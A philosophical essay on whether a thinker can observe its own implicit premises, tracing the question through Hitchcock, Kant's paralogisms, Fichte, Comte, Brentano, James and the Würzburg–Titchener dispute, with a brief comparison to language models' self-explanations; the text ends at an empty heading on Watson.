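# Can a thinker observe its own implicit premises? The limits of introspection and self-report

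## What it would mean to observe one's own premises

Introspection is the process by which people learn about their own present thoughts, feelings and experiences in a way that nobody else can. Philosophers have often treated the knowledge it provides as unusually secure, while psychologists have often found it unreliable. Part of this dispute is whether thinkers can observe their own implicit premises, which are the beliefs, habits of inference and background conditions that lead them from evidence to a conclusion but that they never put into words. Several philosophers have argued that thinkers cannot, even in principle, observe all of these premises, because an observer can never observe all of itself. The answer affects how far we should trust an agent's account of its own reasoning, whether the agent is a person or a language model.

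### Three kinds of implicit premise

An implicit premise is a belief, rule or background condition that a piece of reasoning depends on but does not state. Suppose a man calls his sister twice in one evening and she does not pick up. He thinks, "She isn't answering, so she must be angry." He has stated one observation and one conclusion, but he also assumes that she has her phone with her, noticed the calls and usually picks up. He treats silence from someone who could answer as a sign of anger. He also takes for granted that his sister exists and that other people have moods.

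The man is not being careless. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the philosopher David Hitchcock reports that the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of arguments sampled from scholarly books and 7.7% of those sampled from calls to radio talk shows.

Some of what the man leaves out is simply a belief he hasn't stated, such as that his sister has her phone with her. The belief is either true or false, and if a friend asks whether he was assuming it, he can say yes and begin to doubt it. Aristotle explained such omissions by saying that a speaker need not state what the hearer can supply.

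A rule of inference is different, because it is a way of getting from one thought to another and need not be a thought itself. Hitchcock's method for writing such a rule out as a premise is to join the stated premise and the conclusion into a conditional ("if she is not answering, then she is angry"), then generalise over the term they share. The result is "anyone who is not answering is angry", which the man would reject at once, since he knows that people sleep. A narrower version about relatives who ignore two calls after a quarrel would license the same step, and Burke (1985) points out in *Unstated Premises* that infinitely many additions would validate or strengthen any inference that is not already valid. The man's experience need not single out one of them as *the* premise he used.

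Hitchcock also observes that people who reason this way are not aware of leaving out a premise, even when they are working something out for themselves. He takes this as a sign that no premise is missing, and he describes the unstated assumption as a non-formal rule of inference (Hitchcock, 2017). The lack of awareness cannot settle the matter by itself, since people would also be unaware of a premise they believed unconsciously. But reasoning must rely on some rules that are not premises, because a reasoner who turned every rule into a premise would need another rule to use it.

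Some premises lie deeper, as background conditions that people rely on without testing. In a remark quoted in University of Hong Kong lecture slides, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked whether his telephone call to New York strengthened his conviction that the earth exists. The question sounds odd because a caller isn't testing whether the earth exists. Wittgenstein thought people can discover such premises afterwards. Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, quotes his comparison of them to the axis of a rotating body, which only the movement around it holds fast. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, John Searle holds that beliefs and similar states depend on a network of further states and on a background of skills. If Searle is right, part of what a person relies on is know-how, which they could not find by looking for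 a sentence they had assumed.

Burke takes from the logician Robert Ennis a distinction between the assumptions an argument *needs* and those a person actually *used*. The argument "This wine can't be Port. If it were, it would be sweet" needs the claim that the wine is not sweet, and anyone can work that out from the words. Which assumption the speaker used is a fact about the speaker. Ennis treats a claim about it as an explanatory hypothesis, to be judged by how well it explains the utterance, given the context and what else we know of the speaker. Trudy Govier's *The Problem of Missing Premises* warns that analysts easily import premises that suit their preferred reading. Her warning is about other people's arguments, but it also applies to a speaker interpreting his own. If he works out the next morning what he must have been assuming, he is making an inference that a friend could have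 made. To observe the premise, he would have to find the belief or rule at work, not merely infer that something like it was there.

### Introspection and other ways of knowing one's mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) sets out three minimum conditions for introspection that few contemporary philosophers of mind would reject. It must aim at judgements about mental states rather than the outside world, concern only one's own mind, and concern what is going on there now or went on a moment ago. A man who sees his scowl in a mirror and concludes that he is angry has learned something about his mind but has not introspected, since anyone in the room could have learned it the same way. Philosophers disagree over whether introspection must also be direct, whether it must take some special effort, and whether it must detect a state that existed before the judgement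 about it.

A self-report is anything an agent says about its own states or reasoning, however it came to say it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes Kate, who believes her therapist when he wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. If Kate repeats his diagnosis to a friend, she gives a sincere but false self-report that is not based on introspection.

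The dispute about detection matters most here, because to observe a state is to detect something that was already there, and people know some of their states in other ways. Someone who thinks "I am thinking of a pink elephant" is right because having the thought makes it true. Gareth Evans described a more common case. A person who is asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war considers the same facts he would consider if asked whether there will be one. Similarly, the man can find out whether he believes that his sister is angry by thinking about her, without looking inward.

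This method helps him less with his premises. When he goes over the evidence again, he learns what persuades him now, which may not be what persuaded him at nine o'clock. A claim to have relied on a premise is a claim about what caused a thought, and people can know what they think without knowing what caused them to think it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have poor access to the causes of their behaviour, but accepted that they know their attitudes and sensations with "near certainty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no major philosopher who now defends infallible self-knowledge about causes.

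Suppose the man says he inferred his sister's anger from her usual promptness, when in fact he was in a foul mood and would have read anger into anything. If he believes his explanation, he is confabulating, which means giving a sincere but invented account of one's own states or reasons. People appear to do this in many psychology experiments.

A thinker might have privileged access to their own states, meaning a way of knowing them that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. The phrase has covered claims of very different strength, and Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, distinguishes the strongest. A person is infallible about a state if their belief that they are in it cannot be mistaken. The belief is indubitable if nobody could have grounds for doubting it, and incorrigible if nobody else could show it to be wrong. Winokur (2022), following Alex Byrne, separates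 two further ideas: that self-knowledge is more secure than knowledge of other minds, and that people get it by a method that works only on themselves.

A person can have a special method of knowing their own mind even if that method is not very secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops an image from Crispin Wright in which only one person in a room can look into a kaleidoscope, so everyone else has to ask that person which colour dominates. The viewer may still be colour-blind without knowing it. Privileged access in this modest sense can be tested. If a person's oldest friend, given the same facts, can predict that person's judgements and reasons as well as the person can report them, the reports give no evidence of privileged access.

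### Three claims that do not follow from one another

Writers who doubt self-knowledge may have any of these in mind:

- An act of thought cannot observe itself. William James put it in 1884 as "No subjective state, whilst present, is its own object", a line that an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's self-knowledge entry quotes.
- Some premises never reach awareness.
- Self-reports are unreliable.

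A mind that cannot observe itself does not necessarily have hidden premises or describe itself badly. In a 1978 experiment by Hamilton and Sanford, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judged whether pairs of letters such as MO or RP were in alphabetical order, then described how they had reached each answer. Some said that they had run through a stretch of the alphabet, such as "LMNO", and their reaction times rose and fell with the length of the run they reported. Even if none of them could watch the judgement while making it, the letters they ran through had still passed through awareness one by one, and the descriptions they gave moments later matched an independent measurement.

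On other trials, participants said that the answer had come to them automatically. Those responses were fast, and their speed did not depend on how far apart the letters were. The process that produced the answer was outside awareness, and "it just came to me" was, as far as anyone could measure, an accurate report. This one case is enough to show that hidden workings do not necessarily make a self-report false, provided that the person does not claim to know them. One simple task cannot show that people's reports are accurate in general, and the Encyclopedia also presents evidence that young children make gross errors about what they have just been thinking.

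Listeners sort a stream of sound into separate speech sounds by steps that nobody can introspect. We cannot conclude from this that a conscious thought, such as "she must be angry", is also unable to observe itself.

Kate's case shows that unreliable self-reports do not prove that a thinker has premises she cannot become aware of, or that a thought can never observe itself. Suppose Kate took every opinion about herself from the same bad therapist. Her self-reports would be worthless as evidence because she had misplaced her trust, yet she would know perfectly well what she based them on.

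### The starting position, and a new kind of case

René Descartes (1641), in *Meditations on First Philosophy*, gave the classic statement of confidence in self-knowledge. He supposes that a powerful deceiver is feeding him false experiences, but notes that he still seems to see light and hear noise, and that this "cannot be false". By the end of the Second Meditation he concludes that nothing is easier for him to know than his own mind. Yet a few paragraphs earlier he catches himself making an inference he had not noticed. He would say that he sees men passing in the street, when he sees only hats and cloaks that might cover machines, and *judges* that there are men. He is certain of how things seem to him, but he still had to discover that he was making this judgement. David Hume, in *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise* of 1739, agreed with Descartes about particular states,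 since he wrote elsewhere in the book that perceptions must "appear in every particular what they are". But when he looked into himself for the thinker, he found only perceptions such as heat or cold, love or hatred, and never a self that had them. He concluded that a person is a bundle of perceptions. Another possible explanation is that the self does the looking and therefore does not appear among the things it finds.

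A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then recalculates those numbers, each layer using the results of the one before. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The program uses the last of them to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If a model is given the story of the unanswered calls, it may output that the sister is probably angry. If it is then asked why, it will produce a reason in the same way, token by token. That reason may depend on the activations that led to the answer, or it may equally depend on people's explanations in the text from which the model learned. In the second case, an outsider who had read enough of those explanations could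 have given the same reason. The man's account of himself raised the same doubt, and the doubt applies to the model whether or not activations amount to mental states. But researchers can record a model's activations, change them and run the same question again, which nobody can do with the man's brain.

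## Kant and Fichte: why the thinker is not among the things it knows, 1781 to 1798

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) agreed with Hume that nobody finds the thinker by looking inward, but he did not conclude that a person is a bundle of perceptions. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, partly rewritten in 1787), he argued that the "I" of "I think" is a condition of having thoughts one can call one's own. He thought philosophers went wrong when they treated this condition as a thing they had discovered. In the 1790s his follower Johann Gottlieb Fichte asked how a thinker could become conscious of itself at all if it first had to find itself.

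### Inner sense and apperception

Suppose the man whose sister does not answer notices that he is irritated, then that he is worried, and then that he is picturing her face. Kant calls the capacity that presents these states to him *inner sense*. It presents them in time, one after another or together, whereas the outer senses present things in space.

The man also puts together the two calls, the silence and what he knows of his sister, and concludes that she must be angry. He is aware of doing this, and Kant calls that awareness *apperception*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self* quotes Kant's *Anthropology* of 1798, which contrasts inner sense, "consciousness of what we undergo", with apperception, "consciousness of what we are doing".

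The best-known statement of apperception is Kant's, in the *Deduction of the Pure Concepts of the Understanding*, a chapter he rewrote in 1787: "It must be possible for the 'I think' to accompany all my representations." A representation is any perception, memory, concept or other mental state that presents something. For Kant, the man need not keep adding "I think" to his thoughts, but a thought to which he could never add it would be nothing to him. Kant's reason is that thinking means combining representations. If one person noticed that the phone kept ringing and somebody else remembered that the sister usually answers, neither would see anything odd. One consciousness has to hold both thoughts, and "I" stands for its unity.

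Kant denies that this awareness amounts to knowledge, because he thinks that knowing an object requires both an *intuition* and a *concept*. An intuition is a representation that relates directly to a particular thing, as when the man sees the phone in his hand. A concept, such as "phone", relates to things indirectly, through features that many of them can share, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* explains. Someone with a concept and no matching intuition can think of an object but cannot tell whether it exists.

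Inner sense gives the man intuitions of his irritation and worry, but apperception gives him no intuition of the one who feels them. The "I" is the same in every thought and has no features of its own, so he has nothing to which he could apply a concept such as "lasting thing" or "single thing".

In 1786 Kant also objected that inner observation changes the state it observes, and that nobody can separate their inner states and recombine them at will, as an experimenter would want to. Both objections concern the quality of the evidence, which a more skilful observer might improve. Skill would not help with the "I", because on Kant's account inner sense contains no evidence about it.

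### The first paralogism

Kant's targets were the rationalist philosophers, chiefly Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and his German successors, who hoped to prove from "I think" alone that the soul is a substance, that it has no parts and that it survives death. Kant called their arguments paralogisms. Proops (2010), in *Kant’s First Paralogism*, explains that Kant means an argument whose premises are true but whose conclusion does not follow, because a term that links the premises has two meanings. The version in Kant, in *The Paralogisms of Pure Reason*, the chapter as he rewrote it in 1787, runs roughly as follows:

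1. Whatever we can think of only as a subject exists only as a subject, and is therefore a substance.
2. We can think of a thinking being, considered merely as thinking, only as a subject.
3. Therefore a thinking being exists only as a subject, which makes it a substance.

In the first premise, a subject is a thing that has properties and is not itself a property. A phone, unlike its colour, is a subject in this sense. The premise concerns objects of any kind, including any we might meet in experience. In the second premise, the subject is whoever is thinking. When the man thinks "I am worried", he cannot treat the "I" as a property of something else, but that is a fact about the role "I" plays in his thought. Kant adds in a note that the second premise does not concern an object at all. All that follows, he writes, is that when I think about my own existence, I can use myself only as the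 subject of the judgement.

The word "here" can lead to a similar mistake. A traveller who says "I am here" in every town she visits is right each time. If she concluded that she had stayed in one place called "here", she would be mistaking a fact about how the word works for a fact about her travels.

Kant's readers disagree about where exactly the fault lies. Kannisto (2017), in *Why There Can Be No Future Achilles*, counts three different diagnoses in Kant's text: that the concept of substance changes its use, that the phrase "a being" changes its meaning, and that "thinking" does. He takes them as three descriptions of one error, the confusion of a thought with an existing object of that thought, and puts the argument into modern logic to bring the error out. Let S*x* mean that *x* is thought as a subject, E*x* that *x* exists, □ "necessarily", and *s* the soul:

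- For every *x*, if □S*x*, then □(not E*x*, or S*x*).
- □S*s*.
- Therefore □(not E*s*, or S*s*).

This argument is valid, and its first premise is a truth of logic. But its conclusion is only that either the soul does not exist or we think of it as a subject. A philosopher who wants to conclude that the soul exists as a substance needs a separate premise that it exists.

Like Descartes, Kant accepts that "I think" includes "I exist", but he argues that this does not show *how* I exist, whether as a substance or as a property of one. To show that I am a substance, I would need to find something permanent in myself, and through inner sense I find only passing states.

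Kannisto's version does not meet Proops's condition that any faithful reading must find an ambiguous term. In *Das Paralogische der kantischen Paralogismen*, Kobe (2025) also finds a valid argument, though only in the 1781 edition, and thinks it commits Kant to an "I" that is a substance in the world of appearances. That edition gives Kobe some support, because in *The Dialectical Inferences of Pure Reason* Kant allows the sentence "The soul is substance", provided that nobody draws the usual consequences from it, such as life after death.

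Proops traces this mistake, which even philosophers as able as Leibniz made, to a rule that people follow when they look for explanations. They ask what each property belongs to, then what that thing belongs to, and continue until they reach something that belongs to nothing else. The rule is sensible for an inquiry, but those who follow it slip into believing that such a last thing must exist. The "I" then seems to be that last thing, since the man assigns all his moods and thoughts to himself and cannot assign himself to anything further.

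On this account, the rationalists relied on an implicit premise, a rule for searching that they had mistaken for a fact about what there was to find. Kant found it by analyzing their arguments, which any careful reader could have done. He thought that people who knew about the premise could learn not to draw the false conclusion, but that the conclusion would still look true to them.

The second paralogism concerns the claim that the soul has no parts. If several beings each thought one word of a verse, the rationalist argues, none of them would think the verse, so a whole thought needs a thinker without parts. Kant replies that the unity of a thought might come from many things working together, just as the motion of a body is the combined motion of its parts. The thinker cannot tell from the representation "I" whether one thing in him is thinking or many are. That representation is simple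 because it contains almost nothing, and a simple representation can stand for a complicated thing.

### The circle

Kant's second argument does not depend on what the word "subject" means. Suppose a man wants to know what in him thinks. He has to make a judgement about it, for example that it is the same now as it was an hour ago. But to make any judgement he has to combine several representations in one consciousness, and that consciousness is what he was asking about. Kant writes that we "can only revolve in a perpetual circle" around the "I", since every judgement about it has already used it.

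Later in the 1781 chapter he says more generally that a thinker cannot know as an object what it must presuppose to know any object. In 1787 he applies this to the *categories*, his name for the most basic concepts, such as substance and cause. A thinker cannot get a concept of itself as one more object by applying the categories, because applying them requires self-consciousness. Wittgenstein later took a similar thought further and called the subject a limit of the world rather than a part of it.

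The circle rules out explaining self-consciousness in terms of judgements that do not already involve it. It leaves open whether some judgements about the thinker are true, and even whether the thinker knows them to be true. Similarly, a grammarian who writes about English in English relies on the grammar she is describing, but her book may still be accurate, even though it could not teach English to someone who knows no language. To conclude that the thinker is ignorant of itself, Kant also needs his claim that we have no intuition of the "I".

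The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading the circle as an early version of a point that Sydney Shoemaker and John Perry made in the 1960s and 1970s. I might know that the author of a certain book is over six feet tall and teaches at a certain university, and still not know that I am the author. Adding more detail to the description would not change this. On this reading, Kant means that I cannot learn that something is true of me unless I can already think of myself as "I". That is compatible with my learning a great deal about myself.

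### Unknowable, or only unlike an object

Kant concludes that in apperception I am conscious "only that I am", not of how I appear to myself or how I am in myself. In inner sense I do know myself, but only as I appear. He adds that consciousness of self is "very far from being a knowledge of the self".

Kant holds that we know tables and trees only as they appear, because we perceive them under the conditions that our senses impose. Inner sense has its own condition, which is time, and it presents us only as our own activity affects us. Every act of attention affects us in this way. When the man attends to his worry, he acts on the mind he is observing. Kant does not conclude that inner experience is an illusion. He thinks the man knows his worry as well as he knows his phone, but no better, and so disagrees with Descartes, who thought the mind was the easiest thing to know.

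This conclusion is weaker than the claim that nobody can know anything about the thinker. Kant himself claims, among other things, that it combines representations according to certain basic concepts and that its consciousness must be unified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reconciling such claims with the conclusion by saying that we can know what the mind does without knowing what it is made of. Someone can likewise use a calculator for years without knowing what is inside it. Kant also remarks that a thinking being, as a human being, is an object of the outer senses. Nothing in his argument prevents other people from studying a thinker's body, including the brain, like any other object.

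Kant's argument denies a man knowledge of the self that thinks his beliefs, but it does not make his premises unobservable. He can still state and doubt a belief such as "she usually answers".

Kant believed that much of the work behind thinking goes unnoticed. He called the combining of representations a "blind though indispensable function of the soul", of which we are seldom conscious. He inferred this function, without claiming to have observed it, by asking what must be going on for people to have the experience they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this method as, at its core, an inference to the best explanation. Like Ennis's way of identifying a speaker's assumptions, it requires no privileged access.

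Scholars have long disagreed about whether Kant's "I" refers to anything. Forgione's *Kant and the simple representation I* sets out the two main readings. According to Dieter Henrich and Paul Guyer, consciousness could not be unified unless some real thing stayed the same through its different states. That thing would be conscious of itself without knowing its own nature. Henry Allison reads the unity as purely formal, so that "I" marks how thoughts belong together and does not justify inferring that one thing underlies them. Rolf-Peter Horstmann finds both views in Kant. In 1781 the "I" refers to an underlying thing that we cannot know, and in 1787 it represents only the activity of thinking.

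The two readings disagree about whether Hume missed something when he looked for a self. He did if a real subject underlies a person's thoughts, but if the "I" is formal, there was nothing for him to find, just as there is no place called "here" to find on a map.

The second reading fits Kant's remark in 1787 that the paralogism's second premise is about thinking and not about things. It is harder to reconcile with his statement in the same edition that "I exist as an intelligence", since a mere form of thought does not exist as an intelligence. Forgione tries to combine parts of both readings. He accepts the formal reading of the identity of the "I", but argues that Kant also claims that the thinker's being consists in the activity of thinking.

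Kobe's essay argues that the rationalists lacked a *concept* that could express the "I" as a subject, since all their concepts were made for objects. Many readers instead take Kant to mean that we lack an intuition of the self, much as Hume complained that he had no impression of it. If Kobe is right, a sharper inner sense would not have helped the rationalists, because anything it showed them would have been another object. This reading fits the rewritten paralogism well, but it fits less well with the Deduction of the same year, where Kant says that to know myself I would need an intuition in addition to the thought of myself.

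So the argument shows that people do not know the thinker in the way they know objects. To conclude that the thinker cannot be known at all, one must also accept that all knowledge requires both an intuition and a concept. A philosopher could reject that requirement and say, roughly as Fichte did, that the man's awareness of what he is doing when he draws his conclusion is already a kind of knowledge.

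### Fichte's objection to reflection

Fichte taught at the University of Jena for about five years from May 1794, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Gottlieb Fichte*. Henrik Steffens, who heard him lecture, remembered him telling the audience to think of the wall, and then to think of the person who had thought of the wall. The second instruction puzzled many of them. To follow it, they had to reflect, making their own thinking the object of a further thought. Such reflection may seem to be how people become conscious of themselves.

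Fichte argued against this in a new presentation of his system that he began to publish in 1797. His argument is well known today largely because Henrich reconstructed it in a 1966 essay, *Fichte's Original Insight*. Henrich called the view Fichte opposed the "reflection theory". On this view, a thinker first thinks about other things, then becomes self-conscious by turning its attention back and finding itself. Henrich attributed the view to most philosophers from Descartes to Kant, and drew two objections to it from Fichte.

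The first objection is a regress. Suppose the man is conscious of his thought about his sister only because a second act of thought has the first as its object. If he is not conscious of the second act, it is hard to see how it could make him conscious of himself as the one now thinking. If he is conscious of it, the same theory requires a third act directed at the second, then a fourth, and he never reaches an act that makes him conscious of himself as the thinker. Blunden (2005), in *The Subject. Philosophical Foundations*, describes a similar regress in perception. If a subject must interpret incoming sensations, and this produces further images or ideas, another subject must interpret those, and so on without end.

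Fichte concluded that in at least one kind of consciousness, the act and its object are not separate. When someone thinks, they are immediately aware of thinking. He said that the "I" *posits itself*, which means roughly that no "I" exists before this activity to be found, and that being an "I" consists in being active and aware of that activity.

The best defense of the reflection theory is to deny that the last act has to be conscious. On the theory that the American philosopher David Rosenthal developed in the late twentieth century, the man's worry is conscious because he has a further thought that he is worried. This further thought can itself be unconscious, so the series stops after one step. Kant's wording also helps, because he asked only that the "I think" be *able* to accompany each thought. An endless series of acts that someone could perform is as harmless as the endless series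 of numbers that someone could count. The regress therefore refutes only theories that require each further thought to be conscious in the same way.

Defenders of Fichte find it strange that a thought could make someone aware of something else while he is wholly unaware of the thought itself. They can point to a simpler account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Kant. When I look at words on a screen, that one experience is enough to make me conscious of the words, of seeing them and of myself as the one who sees. No second act is needed, so no regress begins. Sartre later based his own answer on an awareness that comes before reflection.

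If Kant did hold this view, then Henrich was wrong to count him among the reflection theorists. Kobe offers historical evidence in Kant's favor, arguing that he gave up the reflection model under the influence of the Swiss philosopher Merian. In an essay that appeared in a German magazine in 1778, nearly twenty years before Fichte's new presentation, Merian called self-awareness the first act of a thinking being, which all other knowledge presupposes.

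Henrich's second objection concerns recognition, and it would stand even if a single act of reflection were enough. Suppose the man passes a dark shop window, sees a scowling figure and thinks, "He looks cross." When he lifts his phone and the figure lifts one too, he realises that he is looking at himself. He can do this only because he already knows that *he* is lifting his phone. If all self-consciousness worked this way, he could know that only by finding someone lifting a phone and recognising that person as himself, which would require still earlier knowledge of himself. A thinker who turned inward with no prior self-awareness might find a worry but could not tell whose it was. Henrich concluded that reflection can make self-awareness explicit but cannot produce it.

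Shoemaker gave the best answer in 1968. He argued that when I say "I see a canary", I refer to myself without identifying anyone. I don't pick someone out, check that this person is me and then report that the person sees a canary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same idea in Kant's remark that we attach "I" to our thoughts without noting "any quality whatsoever" in the subject. If I don't have to recognize myself, I don't need the earlier knowledge that recognition would require. It may be enough for the thinker to have mastered the rule that "I" refers to whoever is thinking or saying it.

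This answer accepts Fichte's claim that self-consciousness cannot begin with recognition, but without implying that people must start with some rich acquaintance with themselves. Henrich could object that the rule fixes whom the word refers to but does not explain how the thinker is *aware* of being that person. Shoemaker's point does not answer that objection, but it does show how little the most secure part of self-consciousness contains. The man can be sure that he is the one who thinks his sister is angry without having any idea why he thinks so.

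## Whether a thought can be watched while it happens: Comte to the Würzburg laboratory, 1830 to 1913

The French philosopher Auguste Comte argued in 1830 that nobody can watch their own reasoning as it happens, because the mind that would do the watching is already busy reasoning. If he was right, a man who has no idea why he thinks his sister is angry can't find out by watching himself draw the conclusion. Over the next sixty years, most of those who answered Comte gave up part of the position he had attacked. Psychologists then set up laboratories in which trained observers described their own thinking, and two of these laboratories reached opposite conclusions about what thinking contains.

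### Comte's objection

Comte founded positivism, the doctrine that knowledge consists of observed facts and the laws that connect them. Some of his rivals claimed that they too had observed facts, by looking into their own minds. In *Cours de philosophie positive*, Comte compared this to an old theory of vision, in which light paints pictures on the retina. Physiologists had objected that a person would then need another eye to look at the pictures. Comte argued that a thinker would likewise have to split in two to watch his own reasoning, so that one part could reason while the other looked on. He held that this was impossible because the same organ would have to be both the observer and the thing observed.

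Comte made a partial exception for emotions. He believed their organs are separate from the one that observes, so an angry man can notice that he is angry. But he thought the man would learn little of scientific value, because strong passions, which are the most worth studying, leave nobody calm enough to observe them.

*Positive Philosophy*, Harriet Martineau's English condensation of Comte's lectures, presents the argument as a dilemma. The intellect must pause its activity to observe, but that activity is what it wanted to observe, so pausing leaves it nothing to look at. Comte added that after two thousand years of such observation, philosophers had not agreed on a single result.

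Kant's objection of 1786 was milder than Comte's. Kant held that observing an inner state alters it, so the observer still sees something, whereas Comte held that he sees nothing. In *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013) find the same worry as Kant's in Hume, who feared in 1739 that reflection would disturb the workings he hoped to study.

The exception for emotions shows that Comte's argument about organs assumes that a single organ does all intellectual work and cannot do two things at once. This claim about the brain could be false. If one part of the brain can register what another part is doing, the man could notice his reasoning as he notices his anger. The dilemma is harder to escape, because it requires only that watching takes attention away from reasoning.

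Comte thought the mind could be studied. He recommended examining either the brain or the results of reasoning, above all in the sciences, and working out the rules of reasoning from those results.

### What Mill, Brentano and James conceded

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave two answers in 1865. He said that people can attend to several things at once, though less well to each, and that "a difficulty is not an impossibility". He also said that a person can study a thought from memory a moment after having it. James quotes the second answer in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) and thinks it contains the most practical truth.

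Mill concedes a good deal here, because if memory gives us our best knowledge of our own thinking, then Comte was largely right that we do not get it by watching. This still leaves room for introspection, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that detecting any state probably takes a little time, so what a person detects is already just past. But it exposes introspection to the errors of memory. Gilbert Ryle accepted that risk in 1949, when he replaced introspection with retrospection.

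Mill also objected to Comte's own methods. A scientist needs a list of the things minds do before working out which part of the brain does each one. Mill could not see how anyone would draw up such a list, or interpret the signs of other people's thoughts, without some knowledge of their own.

The German philosopher Franz Brentano agreed in 1874 that nobody can observe a present thought, but he denied that observing it is the only way to be aware of it. In inner *observation*, a person turns their attention on a mental act. Inner *perception* comes with every mental act and needs no attention of its own. *Brentano's Project of Descriptive Psychology* explains the difference with a coffee mug. Someone looking at the mug attends to the mug and is also aware, in passing, of seeing it. To observe the seeing, she would have to shift her attention to it, and Brentano thought she could do that only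 in memory. A man who tries to study his rage while he feels it will find it cooling. Bitbol and Petitmengin compare inner perception to an astronomer noticing the telescope tremble while he keeps his eye on the planet.

Brentano avoided the regress that Fichte had found in theories of reflection because he did not treat inner perception as a second act. He also held that inner perception cannot be mistaken. But it is of little use on its own, because anyone who tries to describe a thought or compare it with another is relying on memory again. James remarked that if simply having thoughts were enough, "babies in the cradle would be psychologists, and infallible ones".

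Inner perception may not help the man much with his premises either. While he concludes that his sister is angry, he may be aware in passing of concluding it. But his habit of taking silence as a sign of anger is not a separate mental act, so Brentano's theory gives no reason to think he is aware of the habit.

James conceded the most to Comte, agreeing that a feeling must be past before anyone can name it. A person who says "I am angry" is, at that moment, in the state of saying so, which lessens the anger. James thought this rarely leads to error when the feeling outlasts the naming, as anger and tiredness usually do.

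James was less hopeful about observing thoughts that pass quickly. He divided thinking into resting places, such as an image or a conclusion, and the passages between them, which include the feeling of an "if" or a "but". If a thinker stops partway through a passage to look at it, the passage is no longer there to observe. If he waits for the conclusion, it is so vivid that it obscures whatever led to it. James compared the attempt to turning up a gaslight quickly enough to see what the darkness looks like.

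In the man's thought "She isn't answering, so she must be angry," the word "so" marks such a passage. He applies his rule of inference there, but if James is right, by the time he looks he will find only the conclusion, "angry".

James still called introspection the method psychologists must rely on "first and foremost and always". He thought it was fallible, like all observation, and could be corrected in the same way, by using later observations to correct earlier ones until they form a consistent system. This method works only if the observations eventually agree.

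### Thoughts without images at Würzburg

Wilhelm Wundt, who opened his psychological laboratory in Leipzig in 1879, asked his observers only to judge how long a stimulus lasted, how strong it was, or whether two stimuli occurred at the same time. He could check their answers against his instruments, and Bitbol and Petitmengin report that the judgments were reasonably accurate. Wundt doubted that the method could go much further. In a passage that James quotes, he warned that involuntary and barely conscious processes almost entirely escape observation, because the effort to observe them interferes with them and they seldom stay in memory.

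Wundt's former assistant Oswald Külpe and his colleagues at the University of Würzburg extended introspection to the study of thinking. In an experiment that Mayer and Orth published in 1901, the experimenter called out a word and the observer replied with the first word that occurred to him. The observer then immediately described everything that had gone through his mind between hearing the word and replying. This procedure applied Mill's method to short, timed trials.

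The observers often mentioned images, but they also mentioned states, such as doubt or certainty, in which they could find no image or sensation. Later Würzburg researchers concluded that a person can have a definite thought without picturing, hearing or feeling anything. This contradicted an old and widely held view, shared by Hume, that thoughts are made of copies of sensations.

Henry Watt, another member of the group, gave his observers a task before each word appeared. Given the word "dog", they might answer "animal" if the task was to name a larger class, or "poodle" if it was to name an example. Watt had them concentrate on one stage of the trial at a time, such as the preparation or the search for an answer, so that they would have less to remember. They were often aware of the task while they prepared. Once they were used to it, the task served as an implicit premise during the search,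 since they seldom thought of it but it still determined which answers they gave.

Karl Bühler went further in 1907 by reading difficult questions and aphorisms aloud to observers, including Külpe. Each observer said whether he agreed or understood, then described how he had reached his answer. Wundt called these sham experiments, arguing that nobody can give full attention to both a hard problem and the course of their own thinking. His objection was close to Comte's dilemma, and he was now using it against Külpe, his former assistant.

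### Titchener's contrary reports

Edward Titchener, an English psychologist who had also studied with Wundt, taught at Cornell University. His observers found images, sensations or faint feelings of movement in every thought they examined. Titchener wrote that even the idea of *meaning* came to him as a picture of the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into dark, soft material.

He thought the Würzburg observers had described what they were thinking about instead of the thinking itself. His school called a related mistake the "stimulus error". Someone makes this error if she looks at a table from the side and reports a rectangle, because she has described the table rather than the slanted shape in her experience.

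More observation could not settle the matter. If an observer in Würzburg found no image, Titchener could reply that he had missed a faint one. Külpe could reply that the tightness in the throat an observer at Cornell noticed had accompanied the thought without being part of it. Nobody else could inspect either observer's thought to check. Titchener insisted on trained observers, some of whom could take notes while observing, but their school taught them what to look for and what to call it. Differences between people could also explain some of the reports, since Francis Galton had found in 1880 that some people have vivid mental pictures and others have hardly any. Neither school, however, claimed to be describing only its own members.

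James had seen a similar quarrel among earlier philosophers. Neither side found a distinct feeling that corresponded to a word like "if", but their theories led them to different conclusions. Some concluded that there was nothing to feel, and others that relations must be known by pure Thought, which they considered higher than feeling.

Bitbol and Petitmengin think much the same happened between Würzburg and Cornell. They cite the historian Kurt Danziger, who argued that the schools' theoretical differences turned into differences in their data. They also cite Russell Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey, who re-examined the original texts and found that observers in both places had described much the same thing, something vague and fleeting that seemed to carry the whole meaning of a situation at once. Titchener classed it as sensory, and the Würzburg school as thought.

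Bitbol and Petitmengin use an introspective interview method in their own research, so they have some stake in this conclusion. Two groups could also agree on a vague description and both be wrong. Still, the re-reading explains why careful, honest observers kept disagreeing. They were arguing over whether an experience was made of sensations. James had already listed such questions among those that introspection fails to settle, since a person can have a feeling without being able to tell whether it is simple or compound.

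### Watson's rejection

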